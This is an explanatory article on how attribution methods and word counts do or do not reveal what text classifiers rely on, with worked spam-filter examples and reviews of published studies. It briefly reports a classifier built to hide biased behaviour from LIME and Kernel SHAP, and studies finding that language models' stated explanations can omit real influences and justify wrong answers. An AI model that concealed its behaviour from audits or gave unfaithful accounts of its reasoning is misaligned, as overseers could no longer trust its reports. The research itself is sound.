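All four methods rank "lottery" first. Leave-one-out ranks "meeting" last of the three words that matter, while the others rank it above "invoice" because they also use shorter versions of the message, in which the probability can change more. LIME gives even "the" a tiny score because it fits a straight line to a curve. The leave-one-out scores add up to 0.59, although the whole message raises the probability by only 0.44 over an empty one. The Shapley values and the integrated gradients each add up to 0.44.

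On the log-odds scale, with the empty message as the reference, all the methods return the same scores, which are the contributions. The choice of scale can matter more than the choice of method. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) reports that which feature is most important can depend on whether the Shapley values explain the probability, the log odds or the yes-or-no decision.

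Methods can also disagree for reasons other than scale. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, which limits the output, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who prefer integrated gradients, their own method, on other grounds, concede that choosing between these two answers is somewhat subjective.

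### Anchors and repeated words

Anchors, a later method by the inventors of LIME, produces a short list of words instead of a score for each one. It looks for the smallest set of words that keeps the label the same in at least 95% of altered copies of the text, where each word outside the set has a 50% chance of being replaced by a meaningless placeholder. The list shows which words suffice for the label, not how far each one moves the output, although it looks like an influence display with a few words highlighted.

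*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) compares LIME and Anchors on classifiers simple enough that the right explanation is obvious. One classifier labels a review positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives the highest score to "good" and equal, smaller scores to "not" and "bad". Anchors returns only "good".

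The comparison also showed that repeating a word can, oddly, make Anchors leave it out of an explanation. Another classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For a review that contains "very" four times, Anchors returns both words, but with a fifth "very" it usually returns only "good".

This happens because Anchors replaces each occurrence of a word separately, whereas LIME removes them all together. With four copies of "very", the chance that all of them disappear is 1 in 16, or about 6%, so "good" alone keeps the label only 94% of the time and Anchors must add "very" to its list. With five copies the chance is 1 in 32, and "good" alone meets the 95% threshold. The classifier depends on "very" equally in both cases, and LIME gives the two words equal scores however often either occurs.

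*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) proves that, for linear classifiers on TF-IDF values, an idealised version of Anchors adds words in order of weight × IDF under certain conditions. This ranking doesn't depend on how many times a word occurs in the document, though LIME's does. In tests, the actual program followed this order less closely for confident predictions, because many short lists of words then pass the 95% test and the program picks among them more or less at random.

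### Tests with planted words

Nobody knows the right scores for a real neural classifier in advance, so researchers have tested attribution methods by adding words to the data that they know determine the label. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added made-up words to sets of movie reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest version, one made-up word meant that the label was 0 and another that it was 1. In a harder version, these words determined the label only if a third made-up word was also present.

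They trained classifiers on the mixed data and checked that the planted words drove the decisions. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, these classifiers were almost always right, while classifiers trained on the original data were right half the time, no better than guessing. An attribution method should therefore rank the planted words at the top. For BERT, the table shows how often the top-ranked words were the planted ones, as a range over three datasets.

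| Method | One planted word | Two that work together |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 |

The simplest method, the size of the gradient, did best only on BERT. On the LSTM, an older type of network, its score fell to 0.37 on the Wikipedia comments, while gradient × input found the single planted word every time. The choice of baseline mattered as much as the type of network. The figures for integrated gradients use a mask symbol as the baseline. With a padding symbol, the score for one planted word in long movie reviews dropped from 0.99 to 0.28.

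The size of a gradient also has no sign, so it can't distinguish words that favour a label from words that count against it. This may explain why four methods disagreed about the word "eastwood" when Bastings and colleagues ran them on one review. The word ranked top by size of gradient, bottom by both LIME and gradient × input, and in the middle by integrated gradients.

BERT and the LSTM are old models, and these figures don't carry over to current ones. Delaunay's 2026 audit tested seven open-weight models of a newer type, language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. It used both natural text and planted rules. Kernel SHAP on the log-odds scale, which should undo the flattening near 0 and 1, brought no consistent gain on natural text. With planted rules, it was better at detecting pairs of words when either word was enough, and worse when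 both were needed. So no setting yet works best everywhere.

Planted words are also an easy case because a single strong rule determines the label. In ordinary text, the evidence is spread over many words, and deleting some of them can produce sentences unlike any in the classifier's training data. Delaunay cites earlier work that used this difference to build a classifier that hid its biased behaviour from LIME and Kernel SHAP.

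### Words that language models cite

A large language model can classify a message from instructions alone and, if asked, generate a one-sentence explanation. For the four-word message, the explanation might be that "lottery" and "invoice" suggest a scam. The model generates this explanation as text, without removing or altering anything in the message, though the result resembles an influence display. The model may have relied on the words in the explanation, on others, or on both.

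In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) reviews several studies of how faithfully models explain their answers. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that the reasoning a model writes out can omit factors that influenced its answer, and can justify wrong answers. Madsen and colleagues (2024) found that the faithfulness of such explanations varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation.

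In his own experiment, Patil had DeepSeek-R1 label more than 100,000 movie reviews, news items and encyclopedia entries and explain each label. He then trained linear classifiers on the TF-IDF values of the same kinds of text and listed the words in each text that contributed most for and against a label. DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned more of the supporting words when its label was correct and more of the contradicting words when it was wrong.

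The influence scores come from a separate linear model. They show which words are evidence for a label in the data, much as a log ratio does, and Patil says they do not measure the language model's internal reasoning. Part of the pattern may also follow from the study's design. Patil describes ranking words by their contribution to the linear classifier's predicted class. If that classifier is right where DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, an explanation that defends the wrong label will tend to cite words that contradict the linear classifier's prediction.

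One check in the study changed the language model's input by deleting words from the news items. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.8% without the linear classifier's top supporting words, against 85.4% when random words were deleted. Deleting the contradicting words raised accuracy to 87.7%. The language model could therefore classify the articles nearly as well without the top supporting words, perhaps because the rest of the article made the topic clear.

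However, the check deleted the linear classifier's words rather than the ones DeepSeek-R1 had cited. Testing a stated reason would require deleting the cited words, running the model again and comparing the change with the effect of deleting other words from the same text. This is slow with a model that writes out its answers, and the answers of hosted models can vary from run to run. The test is much easier with models that return probabilities directly, although Delaunay found that some of them change their answer when the same request contains a second question. For those models, a measured influence holds only for the exact request that produced it.

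## Why a frequent word may matter little to the classifier

Attribution methods need access to the classifier and many runs of it. A word cloud needs only the texts, so it is tempting to read one as an explanation of what the classifier did. The reasoning has three steps:

1. This word is common in the texts of the class.
2. Classifiers use the words that are common in a class.
3. So this word drove the classifier's decision.

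Counting how often a word appears in one class does not show how much it influences the classifier. Classifiers do learn from word counts, but what they learn also depends on the other class, the rest of the vocabulary, and how the program prepares and combines its inputs. Any of these can leave a common word with little or no influence.

### Equal and nearly equal rates

"The" contributes nothing to the spam filter's decisions because it occurs at the same rate in spam and normal mail. Real counts are rarely so even. In the earlier example, "of" occurred 2,100 times in the spam and 1,950 times in an equal amount of normal mail. A naive Bayes classifier that counts occurrences would multiply the odds of spam by 1.08 for each "of". One occurrence hardly matters, but ten would double the odds.

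Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, looked for small skews of this kind in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The label of each pair records whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They tested whether each word went with one label more often than chance would explain. If there were two equally common labels, the smallest share that passes such a test would be

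share = ½ + z ÷ (2√n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs and z sets how strict the test is. With 28,000 words to test, they needed a z of about 5 to keep out false alarms. A word that occurs 100 times must then go with one label 75% of the time to pass, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5%. The words with the strongest evidence of skew therefore included "for" and "to", which leaned towards the neutral label, and "there", which leaned towards entailment.

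The team then gave a neural classifier single-word inputs. On average, the classifier assigned a label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher when there was strong evidence that the word was skewed towards that label than when the evidence was weak. On a second collection of sentence pairs, the gap was only 2 points. Full sentences contain other cues, so a slightly skewed word probably has even less effect there.

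### Words that always occur together

Suppose "invoice" and "attached" always appear in the same messages, 200 of them spam and 50 normal. A frequency display of spam prints both words at the same size. Naive Bayes gives each word a weight of 1.39, so it counts the same evidence twice.

Logistic regression, a linear classifier that fits all its weights together, avoids the double counting. Only the sum of the two weights affects its output, so any pair that adds up to 1.39 fits the training mail equally well. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a classifier from fitting chance patterns, then determines the split:

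- Ridge regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights. An even split costs 0.69² + 0.69² = 0.96, while giving everything to one word costs 1.39² = 1.92, so each word gets half.
- The lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. This is 1.39 for an even split and also 1.39 if one word gets everything, so the penalty has no preference.

When words are highly correlated, the lasso arbitrarily selects one and gives the rest a weight of zero, according to *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models*. If "invoice" and "attached" are highly correlated and the lasso selects "invoice", then deleting "attached" from a message doesn't change the classifier's output, however common the word is. Training on a slightly different sample of mail could lead the lasso to select "attached" instead.

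A zero weight in a lasso model doesn't mean that a word is unrelated to the class. *Statistical Inferences for Polarity Identification in Natural Language* (2017) recommends the lasso for finding important words, partly because word counts are so often correlated. The resulting list may be enough to predict the label, but it can omit words that are as strongly associated with the label as those it includes.

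### Suppressor words

Comparing the rates of "the" in the two classes would show that it is useless to the filter. But a word with equal rates in both classes can still have a large weight if it helps the classifier interpret another word. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

Suppose a mailing service adds the footer "Manage your account preferences" to half of 1,000 spam messages and half of 1,000 normal ones. "Account" also appears in the body of 400 spam messages and 40 normal ones, equally often with and without the footer. "Preferences" appears only in the footer.

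| Words in the message | Spam messages | Normal messages | Odds of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 300 | 480 | 0.625 |
| "account" only | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| both | 500 | 500 | 1 |

"Preferences" occurs in 500 messages of each class, so its log ratio is 0 and naive Bayes gives it no weight. Logistic regression without a penalty reproduces the odds in the table exactly, with a constant of −0.47 and weights of 2.77 for "account" and −2.30 for "preferences". The negative weight corrects for the footer, which adds "account" to messages whose senders never mentioned an account.

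The correction is useful. With both words, the classifier gives a spam probability of 0.91 to messages that contain "account" without the footer, and 0.50 to messages with the footer. With "account" alone, it would have to give all 1,220 messages that contain the word the same probability, 0.57. A filter that blocks mail above 0.9 would catch 200 spam messages with both words and none with "account" alone. But an influence display of a message with the footer would show "preferences" in a strong colour for normal mail, and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the word is typical of normal mail.

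A formula in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) shows when this happens. In a linear regression on two standardised inputs, the weight of the second is

weight = (r₂ − r₁ × r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the inputs' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. For a suppressor r₂ is 0, and the weight is still different from zero as long as r₁ and r₁₂ are. In the footer example r₁ is 0.18 and r₁₂ is 0.80, which gives "preferences" a weight of about −0.4 on this scale.

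The problem is well known in brain research, where scientists train linear classifiers on recordings from many channels and read the weights as a map of brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) warns that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place. In the paper's simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so the two channels get weights of equal size. In another example, the channel with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the informative one. Its correlation with the class is only 0.04, but including it raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

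Their remedy for linear classifiers is to replace each weight with the covariance between that input and the classifier's output, which they call an activation pattern. This gives exactly zero for the uninformative channel in the second example, and 0.21 for "account" and −0.03 for "preferences" in the footer example. The value for "preferences" isn't exactly zero because word presence doesn't follow the normal distribution assumed in the brain example.

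Attribution methods don't remove the problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived what common methods return for a classifier with two inputs, one of which is a suppressor. If the noise in the two inputs has equal spread and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is −0.8 times the other input's. Most of the methods gave the suppressor some importance, including the scrambling test, which measures reliance on an input by how much the error rises when that input is scrambled.

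The conclusion to draw from this depends on the purpose of the explanation. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a method should give importance only to inputs that are statistically associated with the outcome. They add that suppressors make it unclear what it means for a classifier to "use" an input. Their criterion suits someone who wants to learn what spam looks like, but it suits an auditor of the filter less well, because the filter does rely on "preferences". Deleting the word from a message with the footer raises the probability of spam from 0.50 to 0.91.

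*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) applied the same criterion to text. Its dataset contains male, female and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences from plot summaries of classic novels, differing only in gendered words such as "she" and "her". A classifier had to tell the versions apart. Every other word occurs equally often in all three classes, so it should score zero under the criterion. Attribution methods on BERT nevertheless gave much of their total score to such words. When only the words for a sentence's subject varied, most methods gave those words less than a quarter of the total. In one sentence, gradient × input ranked "she" highly for one version of BERT and "Bella" for another.

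The scores may still describe BERT accurately. BERT may respond to "Bella" because of associations from its earlier training on other text, in which case an influence display should include the name. The attributions were more accurate for a small network trained only on the benchmark's sentences, which fits this explanation, although the two networks also differ in size and design. No attribution method on BERT did as well as the covariance between each word's TF-IDF value and the label, which ignores the classifier. This is unsurprising, because the test was whether words are associated with the label.

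The footer and the two-channel examples are artificial, and they leave open how often suppressor words get large weights in ordinary text classifiers.

### Deleted words and repeated words

Some common words have no influence because they never reach the classifier. Before training, analysts often remove stop words or any word that occurs in more than a set share of the texts. Suppose "your" occurs in 700 spam messages and 350 normal ones. Its ratio is 2 and its log ratio is 0.69, so it is modest evidence of spam. If a stop list removes it, its influence is zero, but it would still appear larger than "invoice" in a word cloud of the original messages.

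Repetition can also inflate a word's size in a cloud based on occurrences. Suppose ten spam messages each repeat "casino" 50 times, and ten normal messages mention it once each. In the cloud, "casino" has a count of 500 and looks more important than "invoice", with 200. A classifier that records only whether a word is present counts ten messages with "casino" in each class, and gives the word a weight of zero. A naive Bayes classifier that counts every occurrence gets 500 in spam and 10 in normal messages. If the two classes contain equally many words, it multiplies the odds of spam by about 50 for each "casino".

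Many programs use a compromise called sublinear term frequency, which replaces a count with 1 plus its natural logarithm. Fifty occurrences then count as 4.9. So "casino" can have much more or less influence in the same messages, depending on how the program is set to count repeated words, and a word cloud doesn't show that setting.

### Negation and context

A neural classifier can respond to the same word in opposite ways in different sentences. Suppose "amazing" occurs in 300 of 1,000 positive film reviews and 100 of 1,000 negative ones. Naive Bayes gives it a weight of ln 3, or 1.10, wherever it appears. If "not" comes directly before it in 10 of those positive reviews and 80 of those negative ones, a classifier that treats the two cases separately would assign log odds of ln(290/20) = 2.67 to plain "amazing" and ln(10/80) = −2.08 to "not amazing".

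A frequency display shows "amazing" at one size, and even a log ratio gives it a single score, but the word's influence on the classifier can vary from review to review. Gardner and colleagues go further, arguing that in a test of language understanding no single word should predict the label, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can be negated or sarcastic. They accept that someone who only wants to sort real reviews accurately should use the correlation between word and label.

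### Reliance and necessity

Deleting a word from a text and rerunning the same classifier measures how much that classifier relies on the word. Deleting the word from all the training texts and training again tests whether a classifier needs it to do the task. A classifier can rely on a word even if one trained without it could still do the task.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied benchmarks in which a language model must find the step where an AI agent went wrong. In one of these, Who&When Pro, the makers deliberately caused an error at one known step of each run. Xu and Gao used 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game, with 30 steps in each run. They trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF values of words and word pairs. The classifier scores each step by itself and picks the one with the highest score. On tasks outside its training data, it picked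 the faulty step in all 311 runs.

In 46 runs, the agent's written reasoning at the faulty step began with the stock phrase "Repetitive loop". Six overlapping words and word pairs, including "repetitive", "loop" and "repetitive loop", each received a weight of 3.58. Ridge regularisation gives equal weights to features that always occur together. Each of the six ranks below "already", which has a weight of 4.31, but their contributions add up when the phrase appears, so a ranked list understates the influence of the whole phrase.

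Xu and Gao then deleted this phrase and three other recurring ones, along with the text after each one up to the next full stop, and retrained the classifier. The retrained classifier still found the faulty step in 306 of the 311 runs, so the phrases were unnecessary. This is less surprising given that about two-thirds of the runs had kinds of error that had no stock phrase. But the result doesn't show that the phrases had no effect on the original classifier. Its weights for "repetitive loop" were positive, so deleting the phrase from a step would have lowered that step's score.

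Another of Xu and Gao's experiments comes closer to measuring the classifier's reliance on wording. A language model reworded the reasoning at the faulty step in 285 runs, and the classifier, without being retrained, still picked the right step in 273 of them. However, its margin, the faulty step's score minus the highest score of any other step, fell by an average of 1.55 from 3.67. Rewording the step before the error lowered the margin by only 0.27. The classifier relied on the original wording, but in most runs enough other evidence remained for it to give the same answer.

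GPT-4.1, which worked from instructions, responded differently to the same runs. It found the faulty step in 8 of the 53 runs where the reasoning contained an explicit description of a loop or a statement that there was nothing to repeat, and in 175 of the other 257. Rewording the faulty step did not detectably change its accuracy.

The classifier's five largest weights also went to words that are common at faulty steps:

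| Word | Share of faulty steps with the word | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| so | 56.1% | 4.01 |
| already | 34.5% | 4.31 |
| now | 32.6% | 3.85 |
| can | 32.3% | 4.11 |
| keeps | 22.3% | 4.06 |

Ranking the words by frequency gives a different order from ranking them by influence, and a typical stop list would have deleted "so", "now" and "can" before training. Still, looking only at the common words would have turned up several that mattered to the classifier.

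### Skewed counts and identity terms

The second premise is reasonable when a word is much more common in one class than in the other. In naive Bayes, a large difference of this kind always gives the word a large weight. Other classifiers also learn from such differences. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), a logistic regression trained on film reviews gave large positive weights to "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", and also to "spielberg" and "animated", which are not praise but were associated with positive reviews in the data.

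Such skews can come from how people collect the examples. Gardner and colleagues model a collector who starts with balanced examples but rejects a share r of the negative examples that contain a certain word, and draws replacements. Among the examples that contain the word, the share with the positive label becomes 1 ÷ (2 − r). If the collector rejects half of the negative examples that contain "amazing", two-thirds of the remaining examples with that word are positive. Collecting more examples in the same way makes the skew easier for a classifier to learn and doesn't reduce it.

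The best-known case involves words for social groups. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained convolutional networks on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to recognise toxic comments. These are rude or disrespectful comments likely to make people leave a discussion. Early versions of the networks gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

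The counts suggest why. "Gay" occurred in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set drawn from the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share also holds for the training data, Bayes' rule gives the approximate share of comments with each word that were toxic:

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Estimated toxic share among comments with the word |
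|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |

A display of the most frequent words in the toxic class would have put "gay" first, and that word did distort the scores. It would also have put "white" above "homosexual" and "queer", although comments with "white" were toxic only slightly more often than average.

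Dixon and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the counts. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to supply non-toxic uses of the most skewed identity terms, and retrained the networks. As a control, they trained other networks with 4,620 randomly chosen additions. They tested all the networks on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am" or "I hate all" followed by different identity terms. The average AUC, the chance that a toxic sentence gets a higher score than a harmless one, was 0.952 for the original networks, 0.960 with the targeted additions and 0.946 with the random ones. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The improvement is small, but the control makes it good evidence that skewed counts caused part of the problem.

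Later work found that the problem extends beyond a few words and persists. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues found bias in public models when they replaced the artificial sentences with real comments in which people had marked references to identity (*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, 2019). *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews studies in which classifiers flagged tweets in African American English more often than those in standard American English. In another study it covers, a widely used scoring service rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) still describes classifiers as often treating identity terms as signs of toxicity.

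Newer training data is also skewed. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) presents a collection of about 298,000 texts. In it, 70% of the texts about Arabs are toxic, compared with 34% of those about Native Americans and 25% of those with no target group. These percentages may describe the sources accurately, but a classifier trained on the texts could learn to treat a group's name as evidence of toxicity.

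Large language models are also affected, though less so on some measures. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four of them on hateful and harmless sentences that differed only in the group they named. All four were highly accurate overall, but changing the group reversed the verdict on 10.5% of the hateful sentence templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. The reversals show that the models relied on the group's name, but not whether skewed counts in the training data were the cause.

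### When frequency is a fair guide

A common word is likely to influence a classifier if it is much rarer in the other class and occurs often enough in the training texts for the difference to be reliable. To match what the classifier received, the word counts should come from its own training texts, after the same deletions. They should count the messages containing the word if the classifier uses only the word's presence, or every occurrence if it counts repetitions.

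Even then, the argument works best for classifiers that add up a separate contribution from each word. In naive Bayes, a word's class rates determine its weight whatever other words occur with it. In logistic regression, class rates are a good guide to a word's weight only if the word doesn't overlap much with others, since it may otherwise share its weight with them or lose it altogether. "Invoice" in the original spam filter meets all these conditions, and it is both common in spam and the second-strongest sign of spam among the four words.

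Neural classifiers don't combine words this way, but an auditor can still use skewed counts to choose which words to test first. With a toxicity classifier, the auditor could replace "gay" with "tall" in a few hundred harmless sentences and compare the scores.

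## Ranking words over a whole collection of texts

Replacing "gay" with "tall" tests a word that the auditor already suspects. To find influential words without choosing them in advance, analysts run an attribution method on every text in a collection and combine each word's local scores into one global score. They then show the highest-scoring words in a ranked list or bar chart. The local scores come from the classifier, but a common word has more of them than a rare one. Depending on how the scores are combined, the global ranking can therefore partly reflect word frequency.

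### Four ways to combine local scores

The simplest global score is the sum of a word's local scores, ignoring their signs:

sum = Σ |score of the word in text i|

LIME takes the square root of this sum and uses it to pick a few texts that together contain the most important words, so that a person can inspect those texts instead of the whole collection. The square root narrows the gaps between the words' scores but leaves their ranking unchanged.

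Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, objected that this gives common words an unfair advantage, and proposed two alternatives. One is the average per occurrence:

average = sum ÷ number of texts in which the word's score is not zero

The other lowers the score of a word whose influence is spread over several classes. For each class, take the square root of the word's sum over the texts that the classifier put in that class. Dividing each of these by their total gives the word's share for each class, and the entropy of the shares measures how evenly they are spread:

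H = −Σ share × ln(share)

H is 0 when all of a word's influence falls in one class, and highest when every class has an equal share. The entropy-weighted score is

score = [1 − (H − H_min) ÷ (H_max − H_min)] × √sum

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest values of H for any word in the collection.

The table shows all four scores applied to the spam filter, with the absolute log ratio as the local score and the 2,000 training messages as the collection. The last column is calculated assuming that the filter correctly labels every message containing these words, and that H ranges from 0 to ln 2, its maximum with two classes.

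| Word | Messages with the word | Sum | Square root of the sum | Average per occurrence | Entropy-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 360 | 579 | 24.1 | 1.61 | 2.60 |
| invoice | 250 | 347 | 18.6 | 1.39 | 1.52 |
| lottery | 21 | 63 | 7.9 | 3.00 | 2.49 |

The sum shows which words account for most of the movement in the filter's scores across this mail, and the average shows how far a word moves the score of a message that contains it. The entropy-weighted score has no interpretation this simple. "Lottery" scores almost as high as "meeting" on it because 20 of the 21 messages containing "lottery" are spam.

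The sum also depends on which messages are in the mailbox. If 400 messages contained "lottery" and nothing else differed, the word's sum would rise to 1,198 and the word would rank first, although the filter's weights had not changed. Its average would still be 3.00. In a neural classifier, the average could change too, because a word's influence depends on the words around it.

Bar charts labelled "mean" often rank words in the same order as the sum. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) explain in *Summarize with Caution* that the SHAP software package ranks features by their mean absolute Shapley value over all data points, which divides every word's sum by the same number. For the spam filter, the means are 0.29 for "meeting", 0.17 for "invoice" and 0.03 for "lottery" if absent words score 0. With the average message as the reference, the means are 0.48, 0.30 and 0.06, and the ranking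 is the same.

Ignoring signs hides which class a word supports. "Meeting" has the largest sum in the chart, but the chart doesn't show that it is evidence against spam. If the signs are kept, opposite effects cancel. In the earlier film-review example, "amazing" contributed 2.67 in 310 reviews and "not amazing" contributed −2.08 in 90. The signed average for "amazing" is 1.60, while the average size of its effect is 2.54.

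### Noise in common words and chance in rare ones

The spam filter's contributions are exact, so "the" scores 0 in every message and its sum is 0. For a neural classifier, sampling methods such as LIME only estimate the scores. Positive and negative errors would largely cancel in a signed sum, but every error adds to a sum of absolute values. If sampling gave "the" an average absolute score of 0.05, its sum over 1,900 messages would be 95, compared with 63 for "lottery".

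Averaging removes this advantage but creates the opposite problem, as Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) point out in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*. They work with Anchors and call an occurrence of a word an anchor if keeping it in place is usually enough to preserve the label. For the texts in one class, let A⁺ be the number of a word's occurrences that are anchors and A⁻ the number that are not. LIME's score becomes √A⁺, and the average becomes A⁺ ÷ (A⁺ + A⁻). A word that occurs only once therefore gets the highest possible average, 1, if that occurrence is an anchor.

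Their remedy assumes that some anchors are mistakes. Suppose a fraction α of anchors are genuine, and that q is the probability that a genuine anchor is the word in question. The mistaken anchors and all the non-anchors follow the ordinary background rate of the word, p. Then

word's share of all anchors = α × q + (1 − α) × p

word's share of all non-anchors = p

and solving for q gives

q = (1/α) × share of anchors − (1/α − 1) × share of non-anchors

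Mor and colleagues set α to 0.5, which makes q twice the word's share of anchors minus its share of non-anchors. They then smooth the results to remove negative values, which doesn't affect the ranking.

Take 100,000 words of spam in which 1,000 occurrences are anchors. The counts of anchors below are invented.

| Word | Anchors | Other occurrences | √A⁺ | Average | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 25 | 4,975 | 5.0 | 0.005 | about 0 |
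| lottery | 18 | 2 | 4.2 | 0.90 | 0.036 |
| zeppelin | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The square root ranks "the" first, and the average ranks "zeppelin" first. The corrected score ranks "lottery" first, because "the" has only as many anchors as mistakes alone would produce. The corrected score still depends on frequency. If two words are anchors in 90% of their occurrences and one is ten times as common, the more common word's q is about ten times as high. Setting α to 0.5 also means assuming that half of all anchors are mistaken, a figure the analyst chooses rather than estimates from the data.

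The word lists in the study show the same pattern. For toy reviews that a transformer had classified as not spam, the average picked out "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". The square root put "the", "to" and "this" in its top ten. The corrected list dropped those three and added "waste" and "price", but it kept "it", "not" and "but", though the last two may well matter in a complaint. For tweets about the coronavirus, the correction moved "corona" from the top 20 words by square root to position 752.

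### Two deletion tests with opposite results

Both teams tested their rankings by deleting highly ranked words and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class fell, but they reached opposite conclusions about the average.

Van der Linden and colleagues used LIME scores from two neural networks, one that judged the sentiment of sentences from review sites and one that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They deleted each text's highest-ranked words, up to 20 per sentence or 50 per post. LIME's square-root score did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and no better for the first few deletions. The average and the entropy-weighted score both did clearly better, with the average slightly ahead on sentiment and the entropy-weighted score ahead on the newsgroups. They suggest the average probably fell behind on the newsgroups because a word can be influential for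 one topic but also appear in posts on other topics, where its low scores pull down its average.

Mor and colleagues instead drew up one list of 20 words for each class and deleted only those words. A text that contained none of them stayed as it was but still counted in the result:

result = 1/(k + 1) × average over texts of Σ [p(full text) − p(text without the top i words)]

Here p is the probability of the class, i runs from 1 to k, and k is 20 for the full list. They ran the test on two sets of tweets and two sets of Amazon reviews, with logistic regression, BERT and the newer transformer DeBERTa. The average did worse than the other attribution-based scores. The square root and the entropy-weighted score did about as well as the corrected score, so the word lists are the main evidence for preferring the correction to the square root.

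The difference between the tests largely explains the conflict. In the spam filter example, when each message loses its own top word, the four-word message loses "lottery" if words are ranked by the average, and its label changes to normal. If they are ranked by the sum, it loses "meeting", which only makes it look more like spam. When all messages lose the same word, deleting "lottery" changes the labels of 21 of the 2,000 messages, and deleting "meeting" changes 360. The first test favours words that are strong where they occur, and the second favours words that are also common. Neither can show which ranking is better in general. The teams also used different attribution methods, which may explain some of the disagreement.

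The corrected score also beat a baseline that needed no attribution method. The baseline took all the texts containing a word and ranked the word by the share of them that the classifier had assigned to the class. This baseline is weak because a word that occurs in only one text can get a perfect score.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the classifier relied on words from the corrected list. Mor and colleagues wrote eight short sentences, each using a different top word, and added each sentence to every text with the opposite label. They then replaced or removed that word and repeated the test. A sentence telling people not to fret over "this crisis" lowered accuracy by 62%, while the same sentence with "situation" lowered it by 2%. Across the eight sentences, accuracy fell by 32% to 62% with the listed word and by 0% to 8% without it. However, they wrote the sentences and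 chose the substitutes by hand, and did not test words from the rival rankings.

### Choosing how much frequency counts

The sum and the average are two settings of one formula in *TopEx* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2023), a method for comparing language models by topic:

global score = C(w) × sum

Setting C(w) to 1 for every word gives the sum. Setting it to 1 divided by the word's number of occurrences gives the average and removes the effect of frequency. Intermediate settings are possible, such as dividing the sum by the square root of the number of occurrences, which would give "meeting" 30.5, "invoice" 21.9 and "lottery" 13.7. As the exponent on the number of occurrences rises from 0.5 (the square root) to 1 (the average), "lottery" overtakes "invoice" at about 0.69 and "meeting" at about 0.78. The order of a published ranking can therefore depend on a setting that the chart doesn't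 show.

For their own comparisons, Havaldar and colleagues removed the effect of word frequency from the scores and added up the scores within each topic. On Yelp reviews, words about dining had a larger share of the total importance in DistilRoBERTa than in GPT-2, both small transformers. These shares measure how strongly each model responds to such words when they appear, but not how much of its output over all the reviews depends on them, because a word that appears once counts as much as one that appears a thousand times.

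Every setting of C(w) also treats a score of 0.3 in one text as equal to 0.3 in another. Van der Linden and colleagues doubt this, because the size of a score depends on how many words share the credit and on the probability being explained. *NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem by weighting each score by its share of the total in its own explanation, and it averages only over the explanations that use the feature. The tests used images, so how well this works for words is an open question.

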